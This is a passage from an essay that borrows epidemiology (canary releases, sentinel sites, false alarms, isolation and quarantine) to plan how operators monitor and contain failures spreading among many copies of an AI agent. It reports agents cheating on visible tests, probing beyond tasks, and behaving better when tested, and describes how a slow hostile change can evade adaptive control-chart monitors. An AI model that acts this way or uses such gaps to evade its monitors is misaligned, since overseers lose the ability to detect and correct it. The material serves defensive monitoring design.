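Software engineers already use early exposure as a warning in canary releases. They install a new version on a small share of machines, perhaps 1%, leave the old version on the rest, and compare crashes, errors and speed between the two groups. If the new version does well, they extend it to 10% of machines, then half, then all. Otherwise, they restore the old one. The first machines give warning only because they run the new version before the others, not because they are more fragile.

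In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without first releasing it to a small group, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The computers failed almost as soon as they loaded the update, so a small first group would have exposed the fault within minutes.

Some failures are slower. Suppose one group of copies starts a new version at hour 0 and all the others are due to start it at hour 24.

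| When the failure appears | Canary copies fail | Other copies would fail | What the warning allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours after starting | Hour 2 | Hour 26 | The operator cancels the release with 22 hours to spare |
| 20 hours after starting | Hour 20 | Hour 44 | The operator cancels the release with 4 hours to spare |
| 60 hours after starting | Hour 60 | Hour 84 | The others have run the version for 36 hours, and the operator has 24 hours to withdraw it |
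| On a date that falls at hour 100 | Hour 100 | Hour 100 | There is no warning |

If the canary copies receive a new version L hours before the others, they can keep a fault from reaching the other copies only if the failure appears within L hours. In practice it must appear sooner, because somebody has to notice it and stop the release. If the failure takes longer, the canary copies still fail L hours before the others, but by then every copy is running the faulty version. That warning is early enough if withdrawing the version undoes the harm, but it may come too late if the harm builds up unseen, as it would have for the man who felt well when he left the Bureau's gas.

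The advantage of earlier exposure is that the canary remains an ordinary copy, so its weights and abilities match those of the others. Its circumstances may differ, however. A canary group that handles only short tasks in English won't reveal a failure that occurs in long tasks or in Japanese, and a small group may never encounter a rare trigger. Some failures also arise only when agents work together, like the cheating that Vaid's agents copied from teammates. A canary working alone would not reveal them, so an operator whose copies work in teams should release the new version to whole teams first.

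The method works for anything that arrives at a known time, not only new versions. An operator can let one copy open a new shared file or use a new tool for a day before the others do. The method does not protect against a built-in defect that every copy shares.

#### Harder stress

Exertion brings on carbon monoxide poisoning sooner. *Progress in State Medicine* reported that a party of thirty men at Snaefell noticed the bad air as they climbed down and turned back, and that the younger men, who had exerted themselves most, collapsed first. Yant and colleagues noted that people who used canaries tried to keep the birds active so that the gas would affect them sooner. Individuals of one species can therefore collapse at different times under the same exposure if some are working harder.

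An operator can likewise give one copy longer tasks, tighter deadlines, conflicting instructions or problems it can't solve honestly. This may reveal built-in defects that ordinary work would trigger only after months, and the test doesn't require a new version or file.

But a failure under extreme conditions may never occur under normal ones. Toxicologists have the same problem because, as the National Research Council notes, laboratories usually test chemicals on animals at high doses and then have to estimate the effects of the low doses found in the environment. An operator can reduce the uncertainty by testing copies at several workloads, such as two, five and ten times the normal one. If failures become steadily rarer as the load falls, the operator can estimate how many to expect at the normal load. If they vanish below five times the normal load, the defect may hardly matter in practice.

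The test also has to apply the right kind of stress. A model that cheated on the first of Vaid's network problems would have passed a stress test that used only the second, where no agent cheated. A copy that recognises that it is being tested may also behave better than it would at work. And if copies can suffer, deliberately overloading them is itself a moral problem.

#### Faster running

A faster copy resembles a canary more closely than the other kinds do, because the bird's advantage was also speed. Suppose a failure appears after 1,000 hours of experience, perhaps because a copy's stored memories slowly fill with errors. A copy that starts at the same time as the others but runs 20 times as fast will reach that point after 50 hours, which gives the operator 950 hours to act before the others reach it.

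If a failure takes D hours to develop at normal speed and the canary runs k times as fast, the lead is D × (1 − 1/k) hours. This lead grows with D, whereas a head start gives the same lead for every failure that develops with use. At 20 times normal speed, the lead is 9.5 hours for a failure that takes 10 hours and 950 hours for one that takes 1,000. A 24-hour head start is better for the first failure and much worse for the second. An operator worried about both kinds of failure could run one canary with a head start and another at higher speed.

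Hanson expects ems to run at many different speeds, so a fast em would be ordinary among them. An operator can get a similar effect with an AI agent by assigning it tasks without pauses between them.

However, the rest of the world doesn't speed up. Users reply at their usual pace, and a web page that will mislead copies next month doesn't exist yet. The fast copy must either wait for real inputs, which wastes its speed, or use recorded or invented ones, which may lack the trigger. It can therefore reveal how ageing affects a copy, but not how future inputs will.

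A fast copy also helps only if failures become more common with experience. The probing that Jiang and Colditz recorded did not become more common, so a fast copy would have reached its eighteenth task sooner but revealed no more there than in its first.

#### Greater sensitivity

An operator can also alter a copy so that weaker provocations make it fail, perhaps without changing its weights. For example, the operator could promise only a few copies, in their instructions, to accept any code that passes the visible tests. The same promise encouraged cheating in Vaid's experiments. If the altered copies began to cheat on a new set of tasks, the operator would know, before many ordinary copies had cheated, that those tasks tempt copies to cheat.

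An altered copy may no longer represent the others. If a copy cheats after being told that code that passes the tests will be accepted, that doesn't mean its siblings will cheat without that sentence. Further training is riskier because it can remove the defect the operator is looking for. The Indiana cornfield without cms-T was excellent evidence about the cause of the 1970 blight, but it would have been useless as a sentinel for the neighbouring farms.

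The Bureau of Mines exposed canaries, mice and a man to the same concentration of gas and timed their reactions. An operator can run the same kind of test on altered and ordinary copies, and repeat it hundreds of times from the same starting state. If the altered copies consistently fail first, and on the same tasks, they are a reasonable stand-in for the ordinary ones, but only for the kinds of failure the operator has tested. For example, canaries' reactions to carbon monoxide did not show how they would react to air without enough oxygen.

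#### Closer watching

Watching a copy more closely does not change the copy or its work, so it fails no earlier than the others. But the operator may see the failure coming, much as miners could see a canary sway before it fell. The operator might read everything the copy writes, record each file it opens, or interrupt it every hour with questions that have known answers. This helps with failures that develop in stages. It gives almost no warning of sudden ones, because the other copies will have failed too by the time the operator understands what happened to the watched copy.

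Early signs can be unreliable. In Jiang and Colditz's study, agents that opened an unnecessary file had twice the odds of going on to probe. Suppose agents without this sign probe in 15% of tasks. Doubling the odds raises the figure to about 26%, so if an operator treated every unnecessary file as an alarm, roughly three in four alarms would be false.

The Czech brewery's rule of waiting for three crayfish would be less useful for copies. Each crayfish's pulse can race for a different reason, whereas copies that read the same odd but harmless document will probably react alike. Three copies behaving strangely would confirm that the document affects them without showing that the effect is dangerous.

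Operators can also monitor what reaches the copies instead of the copies themselves, just as electronic detectors replaced canaries in mines. A program that scans incoming files for known harmful instructions puts no copy at risk and can alert operators before any copy reads them. But its developers have to know what to look for. The National Research Council values animals as sentinels partly because they can reveal unsuspected contaminants, and a copy doing ordinary work can similarly reveal failures that nobody has yet described.

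## Sentinel sites: how many to watch, where and how often

An operator responsible for a million copies of a digital mind needs to know whether a failure is present anywhere among them and whether it is becoming more common. Checking every copy thoroughly would take too many resources, so the operator has to decide how many to check, which ones and how often. Health authorities make the same decisions when they choose clinics or doctors as sentinel sites.

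### What a sentinel network does

The French network Réseau Sentinelles has monitored disease through volunteer doctors since 1984. At the start of 2026 it had 1,157 general practitioners (GPs), or 2.1% of those in private practice in mainland France and Corsica, and 127 paediatricians, according to its *Bilan d'activité 2025*. Each week the GPs report every patient they have seen with any of nine conditions, such as acute respiratory infection, chickenpox, Lyme disease or a suicide attempt.

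These reports don't show which virus is making people ill, so between late September and mid-April some of the doctors also take nasal or saliva samples from some of their patients with respiratory infections. Laboratories test the samples for influenza, the virus that causes COVID-19 and three other kinds of respiratory virus. A December bulletin from Réseau Sentinelles (2025) reported 2,281 samples in the first three months of the season.

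WHO combines results from many such networks. Its influenza system includes seven collaborating centres, in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States, which help detect new strains and choose strains for vaccines (WHO, *Science, surveillance and solidarity*, 2026). WHO's weekly *Global Respiratory Virus Activity* (2026) warns against directly comparing countries' rates of positive tests, because some figures come from sentinel sites and others from different kinds of surveillance. The figures can also change because people become more or less willing to see a doctor, or because a country changes whom it tests.

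A sentinel network tracks only a sample of cases so that it can get regular, detailed reports with manageable resources. Counting every case in France would require weekly reports from some 55,000 GPs. The French network estimates national and regional rates from its own doctors' patients, and the estimates are weaker where it has few doctors. It includes 15.2% of GPs in Corsica but only 0.9% in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, and none in the departments of Lozère and Hautes-Alpes. It can also easily miss something rare. If its GPs saw a random 2.1% of patients, about 33 people with a new disease would have to go to their doctors before the network had a 50% chance of seeing one.

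An operator of copied minds would face a different trade-off, because a program can count simple events, such as crashes or deleted files, in every copy at little cost. Like the French doctors, the operator could collect basic reports widely and reserve expensive checks, such as paying people to read everything a copy writes, for a sample of sentinel copies.

### How far a failure spreads before anyone finds it

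The size of that sample determines how large an outbreak will be when the operator discovers it. Parnell, Gottwald and colleagues (2015), in *Early detection surveillance for an emerging plant pathogen*, tested a simple rule for this. If inspectors test N plants at every interval D while a disease grows at the exponential rate r, the expected share of plants affected at first discovery is

rD/N.

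*A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2017) gives in full the short argument behind the rule. Let q be the share of individuals affected at a given moment. A round of N random tests finds no case with probability (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−Nq) when q is small. The outbreak is still undiscovered only if every round so far has found nothing, which has probability e^(−NS), where S is the sum of q over all those rounds.

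When tests are frequent relative to the outbreak's growth, that sum is close to q/(rD), because the accumulated total of an exponentially growing quantity is its present value divided by its growth rate. The chance that an outbreak reaches the share q undetected is therefore about e^(−qN/(rD)), so the share at discovery approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean rD/N.

Suppose the number of copies with a failure doubles every hour in a population of one million, and the operator tests 100 copies an hour. The growth rate is 0.693 per hour, so the expected share of copies affected when the failure is discovered is 0.693 × 1/100, or about 0.7% (roughly 7,000 copies). Testing 200 copies every hour or 100 every half-hour would halve that share.

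The size at detection varies widely around the average. Half of such outbreaks would be detected before they reached 4,800 copies, but one in twenty would exceed 20,800 before detection. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of detecting a failure by a certain size has to test three times as many copies as one who wants to detect it by that size on average.

Parnell and colleagues found that the rule agreed well with detailed simulations and data from real epidemics. In the doctoral thesis *Simple models for complicated epidemics*, Taylor found that it is less accurate for highly infectious pests that travel only short distances, if inspectors leave long gaps between rounds. One likely reason is that such a pest soon runs out of healthy plants nearby, so it stops spreading exponentially. A failure among copies that work in closed teams would probably stop spreading exponentially for the same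 reason.

#### When the outbreak outruns the tests

The rule also assumes that an outbreak grows only a little between rounds. If it grows by a factor of g each round, adding up the separate rounds gives an average share at discovery of (g − 1)²/(g × ln g × N), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table compares this formula with the rule for 100 tests an hour.

| Doubling time | Growth between hourly rounds | Share at discovery by the rule | Share when counting separate rounds |
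|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.2 times | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 1 hour | 2 times | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 30 minutes | 4 times | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| 15 minutes | 16 times | 2.8% | 5.1% |

At a doubling time of one minute, neither calculation holds. Twenty doublings turn one case into 1,048,576, so the failure could reach all million copies in 20 minutes. Adding sentinels doesn't help, because even if the operator tested every copy once an hour, two outbreaks in three would start more than 20 minutes before the next test and finish before it. The rule nevertheless predicts that 10,000 tests an hour would discover the failure when 0.4% of copies are affected.

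Health authorities rarely face this problem with human diseases, because weekly reports are frequent enough for an infection that doubles every few days. Among copies that exchange messages in seconds, an outbreak could easily grow large between hourly checks. To keep the expected size of an outbreak at detection to 7,000 copies when cases double every minute, the operator would have to test 100 copies every minute.

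Because the copies are software, an operator can also watch some of them continuously. If the operator monitors 100 randomly chosen copies this way, the first of them will fail, on average, when about 1% of all copies have failed. Faster spread doesn't change that share, but it leaves less time to respond. If the number of failed copies doubles every minute, the remaining 99% could fail within seven minutes, so a program would have to respond without waiting for a person.

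An operator usually won't know in advance how fast a new failure will spread. The model in *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance* suggests erring towards frequent tests, because the expected cost rises rapidly once testing is less frequent than it should be. An unusually fast outbreak can do enormous damage before the next test, whereas an unnecessary test wastes only the money spent on it.

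#### Hidden cases and imperfect tests

A copy may have the failure for some time before a test can detect it. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, added this delay to the rule, along with the chance that a test misses a detectable case. If cases become detectable after a time L, and the test then catches a share S of them, the expected share affected at discovery becomes

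rD/N × e^(rL)/S.

The delay matters most when an outbreak spreads fast. In the example of hourly doubling, suppose a copy starts passing on a false belief three hours before its own work shows signs of it, and reviewers catch half of the detectable cases. The three-hour delay multiplies the expected share of affected copies at discovery by eight, and the missed cases double it, so the operator discovers the outbreak after it has reached about 11% of copies instead of 0.7%.

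A test that detects cases earlier isn't always worth its higher price. Mastin and colleagues compared two ways of finding *Phytophthora ramorum*, a microbe that attacks rhododendrons and larches in Britain. A portable test could detect it after about 3 days, and inspectors could see symptoms after about 14. But the test raised the cost per plant from £10 to £16 and caught 53% of cases, while the better inspectors caught 65%. Because the disease spreads slowly, detecting it 11 days earlier helped little, and surveillance with the test would have cost 1.9 times as much for the same result. The test would have been cheaper only if the disease had spread about 18 times as fast. Failures among copies may well spread that fast, which strengthens the case for paying more for an early test.

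The bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, which has devastated olive groves in southern Italy, is an extreme case of hidden spread. Infected trees show no symptoms for about ten months, while the infection keeps spreading. Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens*, estimated that by the time 10% of trees have visible symptoms, around 80% are infected. Inspectors would have to check 10,384 trees and find no symptoms to be 90% confident that fewer than 1% were infected. If symptoms appeared at once, about 230 trees would be enough.

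### When sentinels are worth having

People may notice an outbreak even without sentinels. Beekeepers, for instance, sometimes find pests in their own hives. In England and Wales, which have over 50,000 apiaries, inspectors also regularly visit 131 sentinel apiaries to look for foreign pests. Keeling, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient use of sentinel sites*, modelled how much these visits add to what beekeepers find themselves.

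In their model, each beekeeper with an infested apiary has a small, constant daily chance of noticing the pest, while inspectors always find it at their next visit to an infested sentinel. Sentinels help more when beekeepers are slow to notice and, more surprisingly, when an outbreak grows faster. Making one apiary in a thousand a sentinel substantially reduces the size of the outbreak at discovery if the number of infested apiaries doubles every week, but even one in two hundred makes little difference if the number doubles once a year.

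A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the number of infested apiaries is I, and each owner has a daily chance p of noticing the pest. Owners then make about pI discoveries a day. If the infestation grows at a daily rate r, about rI more apiaries become infested each day. If a share s of all apiaries are sentinels, inspectors will soon discover about srI of these new infestations. Ignoring the wait for the next inspection, sentinels and owners find the pest at the same rate when s = p/r. Fewer sentinels are therefore needed to match the owners when the pest spreads faster. More are needed in a slow outbreak, because the pest stays in each hive for years and some owner eventually sees it.

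Users of copied minds can notice and report problems, as beekeepers do. Suppose the user of a failing copy takes 100 hours on average to report it, so the hourly chance of a report, p, is about 1%. If the failure doubles every hour, constantly watching 1.4% of the copies would discover it as fast as all the users together. If it doubles every four days, its growth rate, r, is only 0.0072 per hour and p/r exceeds 1, so even watching every copy would not produce discoveries as fast as the users do. Making it easier for users to report problems might then be a better use of money. Keeling and colleagues likewise suggest that teaching beekeepers what to look for may be more efficient than adding sentinels, though such campaigns can be costly. Neither easier reporting nor teaching works well if users can't see the failure, as might happen when a copy's advice is slightly biased.

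They also asked whether inspectors with limited time should visit a few apiaries often or many apiaries rarely. When owners rarely noticed the pest, a compromise of three to five visits to each sentinel per season worked best. The principle may carry over to copies, but the number of visits won't, because the simulated pests took four to six months to double.

Some sentinels can make an outbreak worse, because a plant that falls ill sooner also starts to infect others sooner. *Using 'sentinel' plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues, 2023) modelled the effect of planting Madagascan periwinkles in an olive grove to warn of *Xylella*. In the model, a periwinkle shows symptoms about seven weeks after infection, while an olive tree takes about fifteen months.

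The simulated grove had 1,000 olive trees. When inspectors checked only 25 plants every 150 days, adding 50 periwinkles cut the expected number of infected olive trees at discovery by 54%. Adding 200 cut it by only 39%, because the inspectors couldn't check so many and the extra plants still spread the disease. When inspectors checked 100 plants every 30 days, adding 200 periwinkles worked better than adding 50, but it cut the number by only 11%, because checking that many plants that often would have found the disease early anyway.

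The result also depended on which plants the inspectors checked. With 50 periwinkles and 50 checks every 30 days, the best plan was to check 17 periwinkles and 33 olive trees, which gave a 16% reduction. Checking all the periwinkles every month would mostly have repeated the previous month's findings. With some other numbers of periwinkles and checks, the periwinkles did more harm than good.

An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by letting a sensitive copy read what other copies write without letting it send anything back. A periwinkle can't be isolated this way because it has to stand in the grove, where insects carry the bacteria from it to the trees. The one-way arrangement loses some realism, since the other copies never reply to the sensitive copy.

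### Where to place them

The 131 British sentinel apiaries are spread fairly evenly over England and Wales, which divides the work among regional inspectors. In Keeling and colleagues' simulations, this arrangement did no better than choosing the same number of apiaries at random. When they moved the sentinels closer to where pests are likely to arrive, such as bee importers' premises, 131 sentinels performed as well as about 500 random ones. However, the simulated outbreaks mostly began near those places, so the gain depends on knowing where pests come in.

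A population of copies also has entry points. A failure from outside will first reach the copies that read strangers' emails, browse the open web or install outside software. The operator knows which copies do these jobs and can concentrate its sentinels among them.

If nobody knows where a failure will start, the pattern of contacts is the next best guide to where to watch. *Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (Colman, Holme and colleagues, 2019) compared two strategies, watching either the individuals with the most contacts anywhere in the network or the best-connected individual in each of several separate parts. The study simulated outbreaks on artificial networks and on 16 real ones, including contacts in a hospital and a primary school.

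Watching the best-connected individuals overall worked better when a few had far more contacts than everyone else. When contacts were more even and the network was divided into tight groups, it was better to spread the sentinels across the groups, because popular individuals in the same group tend to catch the disease at about the same time, while an outbreak in another group goes unseen. Copies that work in separate teams would therefore need a sentinel in each team. If most copies consult a few central ones, the operator should watch those, which may also be the main spreaders because so many others read their output.

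Colman and colleagues found that knowing a random 10% of the contacts was almost as good as knowing them all. This helps epidemiologists, who seldom know who has met whom. An operator can usually learn more of the contacts, because its servers can record every message. But the largest of the 16 networks studied had only about 2,500 members, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

Researchers can find well-connected people without mapping a network. Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, picked 319 Harvard students at random and asked them to name friends, which gave a second group of 425. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so the second group was better connected on average. During the influenza epidemic of autumn 2009, the outbreak among the friends ran about 14 days ahead of the outbreak among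 the randomly chosen students. An operator without complete message records could similarly pick copies at random and watch the copies whose work the selected ones consult.

A health authority choosing among towns has to weigh several considerations together. Borges, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated framework for modelling respiratory disease transmission and designing surveillance networks*, proposed a "sentinel index" for the Brazilian state of Bahia, which they divided into 34 regions. The index multiplies three measures and takes the cube root:

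- the region's betweenness, or how often it lies on the shortest route between two other regions
- its population
- the number of respiratory infections it probably exports to other regions, estimated from clinic visits and road travel.

Multiplying the measures favours regions that score well on all three. A region with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 has an ordinary average of 0.6 but an index of only 0.09.

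Bahia already had 12 influenza sentinel units in eight regions. The index selected five of those regions, plus eight that had no unit. The five regions contain nine of the 12 units, but counting units overstates the agreement because five of the nine are in Salvador, the state capital. The three existing regions that were not selected have a lot of traffic across the state border, which the data left out, so their scores were artificially low. An operator who mapped only its own copies' messages could similarly underrate copies that mainly deal with outsiders. Borges and colleagues also did not test whether their network would have detected a past outbreak sooner.

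These placement methods all assume that the failure spreads. To find a built-in defect, the operator should instead choose copies whose work varies widely, as in a canary release. If a failure affects 1% of copies at random, the operator must check 299 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it affects only 0.1%, the number rises to nearly 3,000.

#### Decoys and unused addresses

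Computer security also uses sentinels. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is either there by mistake or looking for something to attack. A network telescope is a large block of unused internet addresses. Its operators record all the traffic that arrives there, including probes from worms that pick their targets at random.

A telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses would receive one in 256 of those probes on average. If an infected computer sent ten probes a second, the telescope would probably detect it within about a minute. It would never detect a worm that spreads through people's email contacts, because contact lists don't include unused addresses.

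The equivalent for copies would be a shared folder, a password or a colleague that no copy has any reason to use or contact. Such a decoy produces few false alarms and can run all day without a reviewer. However, it reveals only copies that explore, so it might catch the kind of probing that Jiang and Colditz recorded but would miss a copy that quietly gives wrong answers.

### False alarms

Sentinels can only report what their case definition covers. For flu-like illness, the French doctors have counted patients with a sudden fever above 39 °C, muscle aches and respiratory symptoms, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Toujours en décroissance, la grippe n’est pas terminée*. Other infections can cause the same symptoms. In the epidemic the article describes, about 1.13 million of the 1.52 million people who had consulted their GP had influenza, so about one in four had something else.

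That error is tolerable when flu is widespread but becomes a serious problem when true cases are rare. Suppose 10 of a million copies have a failure, and the operator checks all million with a test that catches every true case but wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy copies.

| | Copies | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| With the failure | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,010 |

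Of the 1,010 alarms, 10 are real and about 99% are false, even though the test correctly clears 99.9% of healthy copies. If the operator isolated every flagged copy, it would stop 100 healthy copies for every failed one. After a few days of this, staff might well start to ignore the alarms.

Doctors deal with this by following a cheap test with a better one. A second test that also wrongly flags 0.1%, and whose errors are independent of the first test's, would leave about one false alarm beside the ten true ones. Independent tests are hard to find for copies, because copies tend to set off an alarm for the same harmless reason, and a second test that reads the same text may flag them all again. A different kind of test is safer. For example, if a program flags what a copy wrote, the second test could check which files the copy changed.

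Sampling fewer copies reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make any single alarm more trustworthy. With 100 tests an hour and the same error rate, the operator would get a false alarm about every ten hours. It could act only when two copies test positive in the same hour. If errors were independent, that would happen by chance about once in nine days, but the operator would discover real outbreaks later.

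### Changes too slow to notice

An operator can also look for a change in the number of alarms instead of investigating each one. In the example above, a daily test of all copies would produce about 1,000 false alarms each time. If these alarms were independent, their total would normally vary by about 32 from day to day, so 10 true cases would be too few to notice, but 100 would stand out.

Factories have long used control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it strays too far from its usual average, often by more than three standard deviations. These charts are harder to use with digital minds because digital minds learn, so their usual behaviour changes.

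In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this problem in simulated groups of AI agents. In the basic version, five agents with memories asked one another questions and stored the answers. Forty of the fifty questions had fixed answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about the weather. A monitor regularly put the questions to every agent, measured how similar their answers were and reduced the group's state to one number.

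The chart raised repeated false alarms with a fixed baseline, taken from an early stretch of the simulation, as the agents went on learning normally. Helm and colleagues then used an adaptive baseline, which compares each new value with the previous 200, and the false alarms largely stopped.

The adaptive chart, however, could miss a gradual change. From step 400, one agent began answering some questions with a planted phrase, eventually 75% of the time. The chart raised the alarm at once when the agent reached that rate over 10 steps, but when it took 800 steps, the baseline moved along with the change and the values stayed mostly within the limits. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply after the sudden attack but partly recovered, whereas after the slow one it declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

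A chart with an adaptive baseline can miss a steady rise. Suppose a measurement rises by one unit at every step and the chart compares it with the previous 200 values. The newest value is about 100 units above their average, but the rise has also given those values a standard deviation of about 58 units. The newest value is therefore only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which doesn't set off the alarm. The same is true of a rise ten times as steep, once it has lasted for 200 steps. The alarm can go off only near the start of a rise, and it may not go off even then if the rise starts gradually.

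Helm and colleagues also proved that, for any adaptive chart of this type, a hostile agent can move the group by any amount up to some limit undetected if it acts slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag honest learning or miss slow attacks.

One advantage of copies is that an operator can archive the original, restart it a year later and give it the same questions as the working copies, so slow changes aren't missed because the baseline has moved with them. The comparison will also pick up everything the copies have learned, and someone has to sort the good changes from the bad. It would be most useful for behaviour that learning shouldn't change, such as whether a copy reports its own mistakes. An adaptive chart could monitor other behaviour. The comparison can't reveal a defect that the original already had when it was archived.

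### Deciding when an alarm is an emergency

The French network has an epidemic threshold for flu-like illness. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported a week in which the rate was just above it, at 114 cases per 100,000 people. Such a threshold draws on decades of records showing how much illness is normal in winter.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI developers' and governments' plans for loss of control. They define this as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition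 of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise procedures for escalating an alarm.

Past records can't supply a threshold for an event that has seldom or never happened. If the failure spreads, an operator could instead work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it could tolerate 50,000 failed copies out of a million and would need three hours to stop an outbreak that doubles every hour. The number of failed copies would grow eightfold in that time, so the operator would have to start containing the outbreak by the time 6,250 copies had failed. To be 95% sure of detecting it by then, the operator would have to test about 330 copies an hour.

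If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy copies, those 330 tests would also produce a false alarm about every three hours. A single positive result should therefore lead to an immediate second check, not a shutdown. The second check uses up part of the three hours available, so the operator has to test still more copies or find a faster way to stop them.

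## Isolation and quarantine: when separating copies stops an outbreak

Once checks confirm that a failure is spreading, the operator can try to separate the affected copies from the rest. Health authorities isolate people who are ill and quarantine people who may have caught the disease but still seem well. These measures helped end the SARS epidemic of 2003, but they would do much less against influenza, mainly because influenza patients infect others sooner.

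### Transmission before anyone can see the case

Isolation prevents only the transmission that would have happened after it begins. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, built a model around this limit. It uses the reproduction number, R, and the share of transmission that comes from people without symptoms, either because their symptoms haven't started or because they never will. Call that share q. If isolation begins as soon as symptoms appear and blocks a share e of later transmission, the reproduction number falls from R to

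R × [q + (1 − q)(1 − e)].

Inside the brackets, q is the early transmission, which isolation can't prevent, and the rest is the later transmission that still occurs despite isolation. Suppose R is 2 and isolation blocks 90% of later transmission. If q is 0.3, the reproduction number falls to 2 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.74 and the outbreak shrinks. If q is 0.6, it falls to 2 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 1.28 and the outbreak keeps growing. Even perfect isolation would only lower it to 1.2. Isolation alone can succeed only if q is below 1/R, which means that each case infects fewer than one other person, on average, before symptoms appear.

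The table gives Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four diseases. To show the effect of timing alone, the last column gives the formula's result for each disease with R set to 3 and isolation again blocking 90% of later transmission.

| Disease | Estimated R | Share of transmission without symptoms | R after isolation, if it was 3 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Under 11% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
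| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30% to 50% | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| HIV | 1 to 5 | Over 80% | 2.5 to 3 |

SARS patients shed the most virus five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before then. Smallpox has similar timing but a higher reproduction number (R), the average number of people each case infects. If R is 10, isolation alone could leave it as high as 2.8, so health workers would also have to quarantine contacts.

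Covid-19 was harder to contain than SARS because many people passed it on without symptoms. In their 2026 review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues give this as a key reason why the Covid-19 virus still circulates, whereas health services contained SARS after about 800 deaths. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* offers a similar explanation: SARS patients tended to develop symptoms before they could infect anyone, while Covid-19 patients could often do so before symptoms appeared.

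Delays in isolating patients have the same effect as early transmission. If patients stay at home or at work after falling ill, q has to include everyone they infect in that time. Many SARS patients in Hong Kong reached hospital two or more days after their symptoms began. This delay did less harm than it would have with influenza, because an influenza patient may infect several colleagues by finishing the working day.

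The same could happen with copies. Suppose a failing copy causes two new cases, spread evenly over ten hours, and shows its first sign of failure after two hours. If a program isolates it at once and blocks 90% of later transmission, the reproduction number falls to 0.56. If isolation is delayed three hours for a human to review the alarm, q, the share of transmission that occurs before isolation, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the reproduction number is 1.1. The operator could compensate by isolating copies at an earlier, vaguer sign, much as doctors could isolate smallpox patients at the onset of fever rather than at the rash. That would produce more false alarms.

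The formula describes a best case. With an R of 2.5, it implies that perfect isolation can succeed as long as q is below 40%. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a Covid-19 model with a stricter limit. For values of R above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped transmission when less than 1% of it occurred before symptoms. The model included delays in isolating patients and contacts that health workers did not trace.

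Successful isolation also changes the figures investigators see. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* concludes that, as isolation improved early in the pandemic, R probably fell while the share of infections from people with few symptoms rose. If early transmission is 30% of the total (q = 0.3) and isolation blocks 90% of the rest, early transmission makes up 0.3/0.37, or 81%, of what remains. An operator who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that isolation was failing and abandon it.

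### Quarantine or monitoring

Isolation misses infected people who have no symptoms yet. Health workers can find some of them by tracing patients' contacts, and must then decide whether to quarantine them or only monitor them. During the West African Ebola epidemic, American officials first put a nurse returning from the region in a quarantine tent in New Jersey, then let her go home to Maine under symptom monitoring. That reversal prompted a study of which policy works better, according to an interview published by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

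Peak, Childs and colleagues (2017) simulated symptom monitoring and quarantine for seven diseases in *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics*. Under monitoring, a health worker checks each contact once or twice a day and isolates anyone who develops symptoms. Transmission can still occur before symptoms begin and between checks. Quarantine prevents much of this transmission, but it also confines people who never caught the disease.

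In a well-run health service that traced 90% of contacts within about half a day, either policy could contain Ebola. Only quarantine could contain hepatitis A, because patients become infectious about five days before they feel ill. Neither could contain whooping cough, which has an R of nearly 5 and also spreads before symptoms appear.

Quarantine had its greatest advantage over monitoring for diseases that ran their course quickly. Influenza patients are infectious for about three days at most, so a contact can do much of their spreading between two visits from a health worker. Quarantining influenza contacts instead of monitoring them lowered the reproduction number by more than 65%. The advantage was small for Ebola, whose symptoms begin at about the same time as infectiousness. It also shrank when health workers isolated contacts promptly after symptoms appeared, or when they found contacts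 so late that many had already infected others.

A quarantine has to last for nearly the longest incubation period, because an infected person who leaves early can restart the outbreak. In the data that Peak and colleagues used, half of Ebola patients fell ill within eight days, but 95% of incubation periods ranged from about 1 to 28 days. Ending quarantine after eight days would release half of the infected contacts before they had symptoms. Infected contacts move to isolation when they fall ill, so the healthy ones serve the full term. An influenza quarantine needs only a few days, which helps explain why each day of it prevented more infections than a day of quarantine for hepatitis A, whose incubation period is about a month.

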